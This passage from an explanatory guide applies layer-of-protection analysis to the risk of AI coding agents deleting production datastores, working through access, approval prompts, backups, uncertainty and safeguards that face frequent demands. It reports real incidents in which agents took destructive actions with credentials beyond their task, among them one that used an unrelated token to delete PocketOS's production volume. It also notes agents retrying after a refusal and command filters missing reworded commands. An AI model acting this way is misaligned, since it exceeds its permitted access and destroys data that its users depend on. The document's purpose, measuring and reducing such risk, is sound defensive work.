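The 25% also applies only to interactive sessions. A scheduled job has no user to answer prompts, so its attempts either stop at the first prompt or, if the company has turned prompts off, all go ahead. If all of the company's database maintenance ran as scheduled jobs without prompts, the factor for that stratum would be 1, and the total would rise from 6.2 to 6.8.

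#### Crediting approval once

A permission prompt is a protection layer, not an enabling condition. The 0.90 is the prompt's probability of failure on demand averaged over all sessions, which combines the share of sessions without a prompt and the prompt's failure rate in the rest. The analyst may enter this figure here or among the protection layers, but not both.

If an analyst enters the 0.90 here and later adds a "user approval" layer with a probability of failure on demand of 0.1, the value used for the overflowing tank's alarm, the result falls from 6.2 attempts a year to 0.6. The analyst has then credited the same user at the same prompt twice. The 0.1 is also far too low for a person who approves 86% of dangerous commands.

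The hypothetical company counts attempts before any permission prompt appears, so it applies the factor once and removes the prompt from its list of protection layers.

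## Conditional modifiers such as missing backups

Each year the invented company expects 6.2 attempts in which the agent has production access and nobody refuses the call. If no other safeguard stops them, all 6.2 delete a datastore. The company may be able to restore the deleted data from a backup, which is a separate copy. The conditional modifier is the probability that a deletion becomes a loss.

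### Modifiers in a chemical plant

Suppose a plant expects to release flammable vapour once in 100 years. A release kills somebody only if the vapour ignites, a person is nearby and the fire is fatal. With invented probabilities of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, the frequency is

0.01 per year × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.000125 per year

or one fatal accident in 8,000 years. AIChE uses these factors only when a company has set its limit in terms of an impact such as deaths. A company whose limit applies to the release itself would stop at 0.01 per year.

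The probability that someone is present and the probability that they die if present both depend on the size of the area the analyst draws around the release. A wider area is more likely to have someone inside it, but that person is less likely to die.

A deleted datastore raises similar questions:

| In the plant | For a deleted datastore |
|---|---|
| Does the vapour ignite? | Does the company lack a backup it can restore? |
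| Is anybody nearby? | Does anybody need the data before it is back? |
| Does that person die? | Does going without the data do them serious harm? |

Other harms need different modifiers. If an agent emails a confidential file to the wrong person, a backup doesn't help and the sender usually cannot recall the message, so the analyst sets the probability that recovery fails to 1. The remaining modifier is the probability that the recipient reads or misuses the file. For a mistaken payment, the modifier is the probability that the bank cannot get the money back.

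The modifier must also match what the analyst counted. AIChE gives the example of a small building where nitrogen can leak and displace the oxygen. The analyst can count every leak and multiply by the fraction that makes the air dangerous, or count only leaks large enough to make it dangerous. Similarly, the invented company's reviewers judged every attempt as if no backup existed, so its 6.2 deletions need a modifier for backups. If the reviewers had counted only deletions of datastores without backups, the modifier would be 1.

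### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software car rental firms use to manage bookings. The agent was Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was hosted by the cloud company Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

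By his account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it found that a credential did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. It searched for an access token to do this, found one in an unrelated file, and deleted the production volume with a single API call.

| Element | Term in the formula |
|---|---|
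| Credential mismatch in staging | None of its own; the attempt rate already includes such triggers |
| Token that could delete production volumes | Enabling condition |
| API call to delete the volume | Initiating event |
| No confirmation step or delay | Missing protection layer |
| Backups on the same volume | Conditional modifier |
| Three-month-old copy that survived | Conditional modifier, affecting how much is lost |
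| Railway's own off-site copy | Conditional modifier |

The mismatch is not the initiating event because it placed no demand on any safeguard. An event tree sets out what could have happened after the call by branching at each later question:

| Recent backup available? | Can the provider recover the volume? | Older copy available? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Outage of hours |
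| No | Yes | Not needed | Outage of days |
| No | No | Yes | Three months of data lost |
| No | No | No | All data lost |

For about two days, PocketOS appeared to be in the third row. Crane restored the three-month-old copy and spent the Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the database, which moved the incident to the second row.

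Crane says that Railway's tokens cannot be limited to particular operations or environments, and that he had created this one only to manage web domains. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed but the setup process did not make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token could delete a production volume, so the enabling condition is the same either way.

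Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the backups, which affects the modifier. Crane wrote that the backups were on the same volume and disappeared with it. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, and PocketOS now has all its data again. Crane confirmed in a post on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces the post and describes the recovery as "apparently in full".

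The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* instead reports that a three-month gap remained after the recovery. That detail may be carried over from Crane's first account, when the gap was real. Crane's confirmation does not specify how much data was recovered.

PocketOS could not have counted on this recovery. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer, antjanlaban, had deleted the wrong volume with the same API command and asked for help in the thread *Postgress volume lost*. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the public thread mentions no later recovery. An analyst working in mid-April should therefore have given no credit for recovery from the provider's copy.

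Railway has since given deletions through its API the same 48-hour delay that its dashboard already had. The delay is a protection layer only if somebody notices the deletion in time. PocketOS lost its volume on a Friday afternoon, so if nobody had noticed until Monday morning, a 48-hour delay would have expired.

### One deletion, three consequences

The modifier has no value until the analyst has chosen a consequence. Here are three choices for the invented company:

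| Consequence | What it takes after a deletion | Modifier | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage of an hour or more | Nothing further, since restoring takes at least that long | 1 | 6.2 |
| A day's data or more lost | No usable backup from the last 24 hours | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Permanent loss of the datastore | No usable backup of any age | 0.05 | 0.31 |

Every permanent loss is also an outage, so the rows overlap and adding them would count permanent losses twice. Each frequency also needs its own limit. The company might accept an outage every two months but not a permanent loss every three years, so comparing the permanent-loss frequency of 0.31 with the limit for outages would make the risk look much more acceptable than it is.

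A successful restore can still lose recent data. In February 2026, an agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club, a site for online courses. Its owner, Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata), writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that this happened at about 11 PM. His nightly backup ran at 2 AM, so restoring it would have lost up to 21 hours of students' work.

It also matters when people need the data. PocketOS's customers had drivers arriving to collect cars on Saturday morning. According to The Deep Dive, Railway restored the data on Sunday evening, too late for those customers. An analyst measuring harm to them should count this as a loss even though the data was restored.

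### Why a backup may be unusable

The 5% chance that the invented company has no usable backup is made up of several causes:

| Cause | Share of deletions |
|---|---|
| The datastore has no backup | 2% |
| A backup exists, but restoring it fails | 2% |
| Somebody notices only after the good backups have expired | 1% |
| The same action removes the backups | 0% |
| Total | 5% |

The analyst adds these shares because any one cause is enough to lose the data. For the plant, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of ignition, presence and death because all three must occur. Multiplying the first three shares here would give 0.000004, which would wrongly assume that the company loses data only when all three causes occur together.

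A provider's emergency copies may cover some kinds of deletion and not others. *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* describes a production database lost to a command that removed its tables but left the volume intact. The customer, docrocket-mad, asked Railway for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. According to the reply marked as the solution, Railway's safeguards covered deleted volumes, not commands run inside a database. A company that relies on its provider's copies therefore needs separate modifiers for deleted volumes and deleted tables.

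In another support thread, *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, a customer had two good backups but could not restore from them. Each attempt created a new volume that never connected to the database, and Railway's system then discarded it. Railway's staff told the customer that the backups were safe, so this counted as an outage rather than data loss as long as they stayed intact.

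A restore can also be partial. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, relays a developer's account of an agent that passed a live database to a tool as if it were disposable. The tool cleared all 22 tables of the developer's personal project. Backups and other sources supplied most, but not all, of the data. Whether such a backup counts as usable depends on which data is missing.

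*Late discovery.* Railway's customers can choose daily backups kept for 6 days, weekly ones kept for 27 or monthly ones kept for 89, according to Railway's *Backups*. The last clean backup may already be almost a full interval old when the damage happens, so a customer has five to six days to notice the damage with daily backups, 20 to 27 with weekly ones and 59 to 89 with monthly ones. People usually notice quickly when a whole datastore disappears, but if an agent overwrites a few old invoices, they could easily miss it until the next audit.

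At DataTalks.Club, the agent deleted the live infrastructure, including the database and its automatic snapshots, with a single command in Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from a written description. According to Fortune (2026), a setup mistake on a new laptop had led to the confusion between real and duplicate systems. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. PocketOS also recovered its data from a copy it had not known about.

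#### Measuring the shares

These accounts describe how backups fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because a company that restores its data quickly has little reason to write about it. Independent measurements of backup coverage and restore failure are hard to find, and companies that sell backups benefit from making the problem look large. All the shares in the table are invented, and a real company would need to measure its own.

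To estimate coverage, the company can check every production datastore for a recent backup that the agent cannot delete. It then has to weight the result by where deletions happen. Suppose two of its 100 datastores have no backup and both look like test databases. Agents may be more likely to delete these two by mistake. If they account for 20% of deletions rather than 2%, the total in the table rises from 5% to 23%, and the company loses 1.4 datastores a year instead of 0.31.

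Measuring how often restores fail requires test restores. After his incident, Grigorev set up a program that creates a new database from the latest backup every night, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a simple query on it. By the rule of three, 60 successful restores in a row give a 95% upper limit of 5% on the failure rate, and a year of nightly successes lowers it to 0.8%. The test has to be thorough, because a query that counts the rows in one table would not detect that another table is missing. Nightly tests of one datastore provide little information about datastores with different settings.

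In October 2026, a Swedish television production lost the finished edit of an entire season of *The Challenge*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* cites a newspaper's sources who blame an AI agent, while the broadcaster, TV4, blames "the human factor". The programme director attributes the loss to a failed backup system. The raw footage survived, so the team could edit the season again. It is doubtful that this is an example of a harmful agent, but the cause of the deletion does not matter for these measurements, so the case is still useful as an example of a failed backup.

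### When agents can reach the backups

With a 5% chance of no usable backup, the invented company expects

6.2 deletions per year × 0.05 = 0.31 losses per year

or about one every three years. This assumes that a deletion never removes the backups as well. Let q be the share of deletions that do. The other deletions still have the original 5% chance of causing a loss, so

probability of no usable backup = q + (1 − q) × 0.05

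| Share of deletions that also remove the backups | Probability of no usable backup | Losses per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.31 |
| 5% | 9.75% | 0.60 |
| 30% | 33.5% | 2.1 |
| 100% | 100% | 6.2 |

If the backups are on the same volume as the data and the agent deletes the volume, q is 100% for that method. If they are elsewhere but the agent's credentials cover them, q depends on how much the agent deletes. An agent that drops one database may leave the backups alone, while one that clears out a whole cloud account will probably delete them too. The share of deletions in which the agent could reach the backups is therefore an upper limit on q.

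Making restores more reliable hardly reduces losses while q is high. When q is 30%, lowering the restore failure rate from 5% to 1% reduces losses only from 2.1 to 1.9 a year. Moving the backups to an account that no agent can access reduces them to 0.31 a year.

### Modifier or protection layer

A backup can also enter the formula as a protection layer with its own probability of failure on demand. AIChE explains that risk analysts have generally used conditional modifiers for factors unrelated to system failures. One such factor is whether somebody is standing near a leak. A failed restore is a system failure, so a backup fits better as a protection layer.

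A backup counts as a layer only if it survives whatever the agent did, it can be restored fast enough to prevent the chosen harm, and the company knows from tests how often restoring it fails. For example, an overnight restore can be a layer against permanent loss but not against a one-hour outage.

DataTalks.Club's automatic snapshots would have failed the first requirement. The backups that Grigorev added afterwards come closer, because Terraform does not manage them and he tests a restore every night. Copies with the same provider may still not be independent enough. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of a large Australian fund, and copies in another region did not prevent the loss. The fund would have lost everything it stored with Google if it had not kept a backup with a different company, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s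 infra* (2024).

Either choice gives 0.31 losses a year for the invented company if the probability is 5%. Entering the backup in both places gives

6.2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.016 losses per year

or one in about 65 years, which is 20 times too low. The mistake is easy to make when one person fills in the list of safeguards and another estimates the consequences. AIChE's description of the modifier for financial harm helps to avoid it, because that modifier is the probability of a significant loss regardless of whether any independent layers are present. If the backup is a layer, the modifier has to describe what would happen without it.

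The invented company has not yet tested its restores, so it keeps the backup as a modifier. If it moves the backups out of the agents' reach and starts testing restores nightly, it can count them as a layer instead and should then set the modifier to 1.

A company with a second backup can multiply the two failure probabilities to get the chance that both fail, provided the failures are independent. It must first check that no single mistake, such as sharing a password between the backups or excluding the same datastore from each, could disable both.

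### Several modifiers at once

An analyst can make almost any design look safe by adding modifiers. Suppose somebody at the invented company argues that only 20% of its datastores matter to customers, that customers urgently need the data 30% of the time, and that staff cannot rebuild it from other records 30% of the time. Each claim sounds reasonable. Together with the 5% for backups, they give

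6.2 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0056 per year

or one serious loss in about 180 years. Agents at this company would still be deleting a production datastore every two months.

If each of the four modifiers is half what it should be, the result is too low by a factor of 16. The modifiers may also depend on each other, since a datastore that matters to few customers is probably less likely to have a backup or a second set of records. Analysts may also choose modifiers to get a particular result, as the client of Bridges and colleagues apparently did.

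AIChE describes setting the probability of ignition to 1, which leaves that modifier out, as the easiest approach. But this can significantly overstate the risk, and it does not separate releases that are likely to ignite from those that rarely do. Ignoring backups causes the same problems. If one datastore has tested copies in a separate account and another has none, they look equally risky when they have the same number of deletions, and the company cannot tell which one to fix first.

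AIChE mentions that companies can limit how much credit analysts take for these factors. The invented company could allow only modifiers it has measured. It would then keep the 5% for missing backups, once it has checked that figure, and exclude the other three. It should also report the 6.2 deletions a year beside the 0.31 losses, so a manager can see how much of the apparent safety depends on the backups.

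## Putting the numbers together and checking them

The invented company's estimate has four inputs. Only the approval figure comes from real measurements, and the others are invented.

| Step | Factor | Events a year | Source | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to delete a production datastore | | 19.6 | Six attempts in 52,000 sessions read | Fair, but code editing had none |
| Agent has production access | 0.35 | 6.9 | Credential scans in each stratum | Fair, but attempts may be more common where access exists |
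| No person stops the call | 0.90 | 6.2 | Anthropic's figures for approval prompts | Borrowed from other users, with little effect on the result |
| No usable backup | 0.05 | 0.31 | Assumed shares, with no test restores | Weak |

The 0.35 is the overall factor that results from applying each stratum's own access share.

The table does not account for any other safeguards, such as the company's command filter. The analyst would enter the filter next as a protection layer with its own probability of failure on demand (PFD). Without any of these other safeguards, the company should expect 0.31 permanent losses a year.

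### How uncertain the result is

The formula multiplies its terms, so the logarithm of the result is the sum of the logarithms of the terms. If the errors in the terms are independent, the variances of those logarithms also add. Slob (1994), in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*, points out that this makes the calculation simple enough for a desk calculator when each uncertainty is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve.

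The company's count has a relative standard deviation of about 0.40, which is the standard deviation divided by the estimate. This figure applies to the 6.9 attempts with access. Four-fifths of those come from database maintenance, where reviewers found only four attempts. The variance of the logarithm is

ln(1 + 0.40²) = 0.148

For the other two inputs, the analyst judges how far off the value could be. Suppose the company is 95% sure that the access factor is within a factor of 2 of the truth, and that the backup factor is within a factor of 3. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, so the variances are

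access: (ln 2 / 1.96)² = 0.125

backups: (ln 3 / 1.96)² = 0.314

The three variances add up to 0.587, and the square root of that is 0.77. The 95% range therefore extends by a factor of e^(1.96 × 0.77), or about 4.5, in either direction. The company should expect 0.31 losses a year, with a range of 0.07 to 1.4, or between one loss in 14 years and three in two years.

This sum omits the approval factor because it hardly affects the result. Even if it could be wrong by a factor of 1.4, the final range would widen only from a factor of 4.5 to a factor of 4.7. Clustering matters slightly more, since with a dispersion factor of 2 the range would be a factor of 5.3.

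Independence is the weakest assumption. Bridges and colleagues expect the errors in a LOPA to err in the same direction, because the same management systems determine how well a site maintains all of its equipment. A company that leaves production passwords in settings files may well neglect its backups too. If the errors in access and backups always moved together, their standard deviations would add instead of their variances, and the range would be a factor of 7 either way, from 0.04 to 2.2 losses a year. The counting error is different because it depends on which sessions the reviewers read by chance.

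Bridges and colleagues also say that a result cannot be more accurate than its least certain input. It is usually less accurate. For example, if three independent inputs are each known within a factor of 10, their product is known only within a factor of about 54.

### Which input to measure better

The same variances show where more measurement would help most:

| Input | Variance | Share of the total | Range of the result if this input were exact |
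|---|---|---|---|
| Count of attempts | 0.148 | 25% | Factor of 3.7 |
| Production access | 0.125 | 21% | Factor of 3.8 |
| No usable backup | 0.314 | 53% | Factor of 2.8 |

The backup factor accounts for more than half of the uncertainty, and it is probably the easiest to improve. If the company checked every datastore and ran test restores until it knew the factor within 1.5, the range of the result would shrink from 4.5 to 3.0. Reading another 52,000 sessions would take 2,600 hours and shrink the range only to 4.1.

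Logs are still worth reading because the number of deletions does not depend on backups. For a company worried about outages, the count of attempts is therefore the largest source of uncertainty.

When the formula contains sums as well as products, an analyst can change one input slightly, recalculate, and see how much the result changes. Freeman (2013), in *Simplified Uncertainty Analysis of LOPA Results*, tested this method against exact derivatives and found errors of at most 16%. His example took five calculations, compared with about 10,000 for a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for every input. For the invented company, raising the share of database sessions with access by 10% raises the losses by 8%, while the same increase for code editing raises them by less than 0.1%.

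### Rounding to powers of ten

LOPA normally rounds each value to a power of ten. For the invented company, the result then depends heavily on when and how the analyst rounds:

| Method | Calculation | Losses a year |
|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 19.6 × 0.35 × 0.90 × 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Each input to the nearest power of ten | 10 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 | 1 |
| Each input up to the next power of ten | 100 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 | 10 |
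| Only the result, to the nearest power of ten | 0.31 | 0.1 |

The third row is impossible because the company cannot lose ten datastores a year if its agents delete only six. The last row is almost arbitrary, since a slightly higher estimate would have passed 0.316, the midpoint between 0.1 and 1 on a logarithmic scale, and rounded to 1.

Rounding to powers of ten also distorts the estimated size of an improvement. If the company halved the share of database sessions with access, deletions would fall from 6.2 to 3.7 a year and losses from 0.31 to about 0.18. Rounding only the result would hide the change, because both loss figures round to 0.1. Rounding each input would make it look like a tenfold improvement, because the access factor falls from 0.35, which rounds to 1, to 0.21, which rounds to 0.1.

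Powers of ten are precise enough for a plant where every input is a conventional value and each layer reduces the risk by a factor of 10 or 100. They are too coarse for this calculation, where two of the three factors lie between 0.1 and 1. For calculations with conditional modifiers, Bridges and colleagues similarly advise keeping the digits until the end and rounding once. Here the analyst can write "about 0.3 a year, probably between 0.07 and 1.4", but a third digit would be meaningless.

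### Checking the estimate against events

A calculation can look careful and still be badly wrong. Bridges and colleagues give an example from nuclear power, where licensees had to show that a reactor's core would melt no more than about once in a million years. They count eight meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, or roughly one per thousand reactor-years. Their count pools reactors of many designs and countries, and it includes three meltdowns that they say were never published. The five published meltdowns alone still give a rate about 600 times the calculated one.

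Nobody could have checked a frequency of one in a million years against a few years of operation. The invented company is better able to check its formula because the formula also predicts events that happen several times a year.

If the company expects 6.2 executed deletions a year and they are independent, the probability of a year with none is

e^(−6.2) = 0.002

or 0.2%. A clean year would therefore be strong evidence that the estimate is too high. In about 97% of years, the company should see between 2 and 12 deletions.

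A year without a loss provides far less information. If the estimate of 0.31 a year is right, the probability of a loss-free year is e^(−0.31), or 73%. The probability is 93% at the bottom of the range and 25% at the top, so one loss-free year is very weak evidence that the rate is low. It would take almost ten loss-free years in a row to reject the estimate at 95% confidence.

The 0.2% chance of a year with no deletions assumes an average of exactly 6.2 a year. Uncertainty in the count and in access gives that average a range of 2.2 to 17. At 2.2, 11% of years would have no deletions. Clustering also makes such years more common, and a dispersion factor of 2 raises the probability from 0.2% to about 1.4% even if the average is exactly 6.2. Such a year would still rule out the upper half of the range.

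The prediction of 6.2 deletions a year also assumes that no other safeguard acts. If the command filter stops nine in ten of the calls that get past the permission prompt, only 0.62 deletions a year will go through, and 54% of years will have none. To check the prediction, the company should add the calls that the filter blocked to the deletions that went through, and compare the total with 6.2.

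The datastores' audit trails are the best source for the deletions themselves, because they do not depend on the detectors and reviewers that produced the original count. An analyst who used the same detector for the estimate and the check would miss the same attempts in both.

Comparing several steps helps locate a mistake. Suppose next year's review again puts the number of attempts at about 20, but the audit trails and the filter together show only one in which the agent had access and got past the approval prompt. The estimated attempt rate is probably about right, and the company should check the access factor first, because the approval prompt stops so few attempts. If the review puts the number at 60, the agent or its work has changed, or the first estimate was wrong.

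### When safeguards face frequent demands

LOPA comes from plants where a safeguard may wait years before anyone needs it. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industry, distinguishes three modes of operation, which Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, set out as follows:

| Mode | When the safeguard acts |
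|---|---|
| Low demand | On demand, at most once a year |
| High demand | On demand, more than once a year |
| Continuous | All the time, as part of normal operation |

King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* reports a small survey of plants in which only 1 to 10% of safety functions were in high-demand mode. High-demand mode will be common for agents. For example, the invented company's command filter would face at least six demands a year.

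Multiplying can go wrong in high-demand mode because hardware that fails often stays failed. King (2013), in *SIL Determination*, gives the example of a shutdown system that fails silently 0.04 times a year, or once in 25 years. Technicians test it once a year, so the PFD is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. With one demand in ten years, the usual calculation gives

0.1 per year × 0.02 = 0.002 accidents per year

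This result is reasonable, but with 100 demands a year the same calculation gives two accidents a year, even though the system fails only once in 25 years. That figure is right only if a failed system lets through about 50 accidents before its next test. In practice, people would find and repair the fault after the first one.

King's formula for the accident frequency allows for this. If the system fails λ times a year, faces D demands a year and is due a test every T years, then

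accident frequency = λ × (1 − e^(−DT/2))

The term in brackets is the probability that at least one demand arrives in the half-interval during which a typical failure stays hidden. When demands are rare, the formula gives almost the same result as multiplying D by the PFD. As demands become more frequent, the term approaches 1 and the accident frequency approaches λ, which is 0.04 a year here.

Bridges and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a layer with a PFD of 0.01, a yearly test and ten demands a year. Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD gives 0.1 accidents a year. But the layer fails only 0.02 times a year, so the correct figure is about a fifth of that. They put the boundary at two demands per test interval, which was also a criterion in the 1998 edition of a related standard.

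#### When multiplying is still valid

Software safeguards often fail differently, on some calls but not others. A command filter may work on one call and miss the next because the agent wrote the command in an unfamiliar form. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* describes software like this as a Bernoulli process, in which every demand has the same probability of failure however many came before. There is therefore no hidden fault for the first accident to reveal.

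In that case, multiplying is valid at any demand rate. If the filter misses 10% of calls, 6.2 demands a year lead to 0.62 deletions a year, and 620 lead to 62. The same applies to a person who approves 86% of dangerous calls.

The filter can also develop a persistent fault, for example if an update silently switches it off. Suppose this happens once in five years and somebody tests the filter once a year. The PFD is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, the same as before, but the two cases lead to different results:

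| Why the filter's PFD is 0.1 | Deletions a year |
|---|---|
| It misses one call in ten | 0.62 |
| It is off, and nobody repairs it before the yearly test | 0.62 |
| It is off, and the first deletion leads to a repair | 0.19 |

The last row comes from King's formula, 0.2 × (1 − e^(−3.1)). It applies only if the company would notice the first deletion, trace it to the filter and fix the filter before the next deletion. Agents can run thousands of sessions in a day, so this assumption may be too optimistic.

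Frequent testing nearly removes the problem. In Lundteigen and colleagues' example of a pressure safeguard with 20 demands a year, meeting a strict target would take about 359 tests a year, which is unrealistic for valves that wear out. The filter is software and doesn't wear out, so the company can test it every night with a harmless imitation of a deletion. A silent fault then lasts half a day on average, which adds less than 0.0003 to the PFD. The analyst can go back to multiplying by the share of calls that the filter misses.

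That share depends on the mix of calls, so a filter that catches direct commands but misses scripts will miss a larger share once agents start writing more scripts. Each retry is also another demand on the filter. If the agent tries twice and each try independently has a 10% chance of getting through, the chance that the event ends in a deletion is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

Zhao and colleagues found that ignoring retries could reverse a decision. They had set a limit of 25% on the share of runs causing harm. With their first gate, that share would have been 24.5% if a refusal had ended the run. In live runs, where agents could try again, it was 28.8%.

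### When the estimate goes out of date

A change in the mix of tasks is the easiest to correct for, because the company only has to update the number of sessions in each stratum. If infrastructure and database sessions each grow by half, deletions rise from 6.2 to 9.3 a year and losses from 0.31 to 0.46. This correction works as long as the new sessions resemble the old ones in their stratum.

New tools are harder to account for. A tool for managing cloud storage lets agents delete data in ways that were not possible when reviewers read the logs, and it may come with new credentials. The company should repeat its scans and start a new count for the sessions that use the tool.

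Dividing a job between several agents can also change the rate of harm. Zhao and colleagues had one agent continue from the files that another had left. The second agent's rate of harm was 17.8% when it started in a clean workspace, but 11.5% in the relay. Both agents caused harm in four times as many relays as would be expected if their failures were independent. A company that adds a second agent to check the first therefore shouldn't multiply their error rates.

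Counts of an old model's attempts are weaker evidence about a new model than about the old one. When Zhao and colleagues replayed 99 logged runs, the old model reproduced all of them, but a new model reproduced none exactly. The old logs alone therefore could not settle anything about the new model's harm. Exact reproduction is a strict test, though, since a model can choose different words and commands and still cause harm equally often, so the old counts remain some evidence about the new model.

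An analyst can reflect this by giving the old counts less weight. For database maintenance, the estimate uses 4.5 attempts (four found, plus 0.5 from the Jeffreys prior) in 4,000 sessions. A weight of 0.25 reduces these to 1.125 attempts in 1,000 sessions. The estimate is still 11.3 attempts a year, but its relative standard deviation doubles from 0.47 to 0.94.

New logs then count in full. If reviewers read 1,000 sessions with the new model and find no attempts, the estimate becomes

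10,000 × 1.125/2,000 = 5.6 attempts a year

At full weight, the old counts would have kept it at 9.0.

The weight should depend on how much rates usually change between versions. Let c be the relative standard deviation of that change, and a the number of attempts behind the old estimate. Then a reasonable weight is

w = 1 / (1 + a × c²)

For a = 4.5 and c = 0.8, the weight is 0.26. The company has too few deletion attempts to measure c directly, but it could compare how often the filter blocked any command under each of the last few versions. If c is close to zero, the old counts keep nearly all their weight.

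The other inputs go out of date too. The backup factor, for example, changes when a team adds a datastore without a backup.

### Errors and how they show

Most mistakes in these calculations leave a visible sign:

| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| Multiplying by production access twice | Audit trails show several times more deletions than predicted |
| Using one access share for all work | The total changes sharply when the analyst splits sessions into strata |
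| Crediting a safeguard twice | The same prompt, person or backup appears in two rows |
| Multiplying two frequencies | The result is in "per year squared" |
| Rounding every input up | Predicted losses exceed predicted deletions |
| Ignoring repairs in high-demand mode | Predicted accidents outnumber the safeguard's own failures |
| Adding modifiers to reach a target | Earlier versions of the worksheet lack them and miss the target |
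| Relying on old counts | The logs name a different model version from the one in use |
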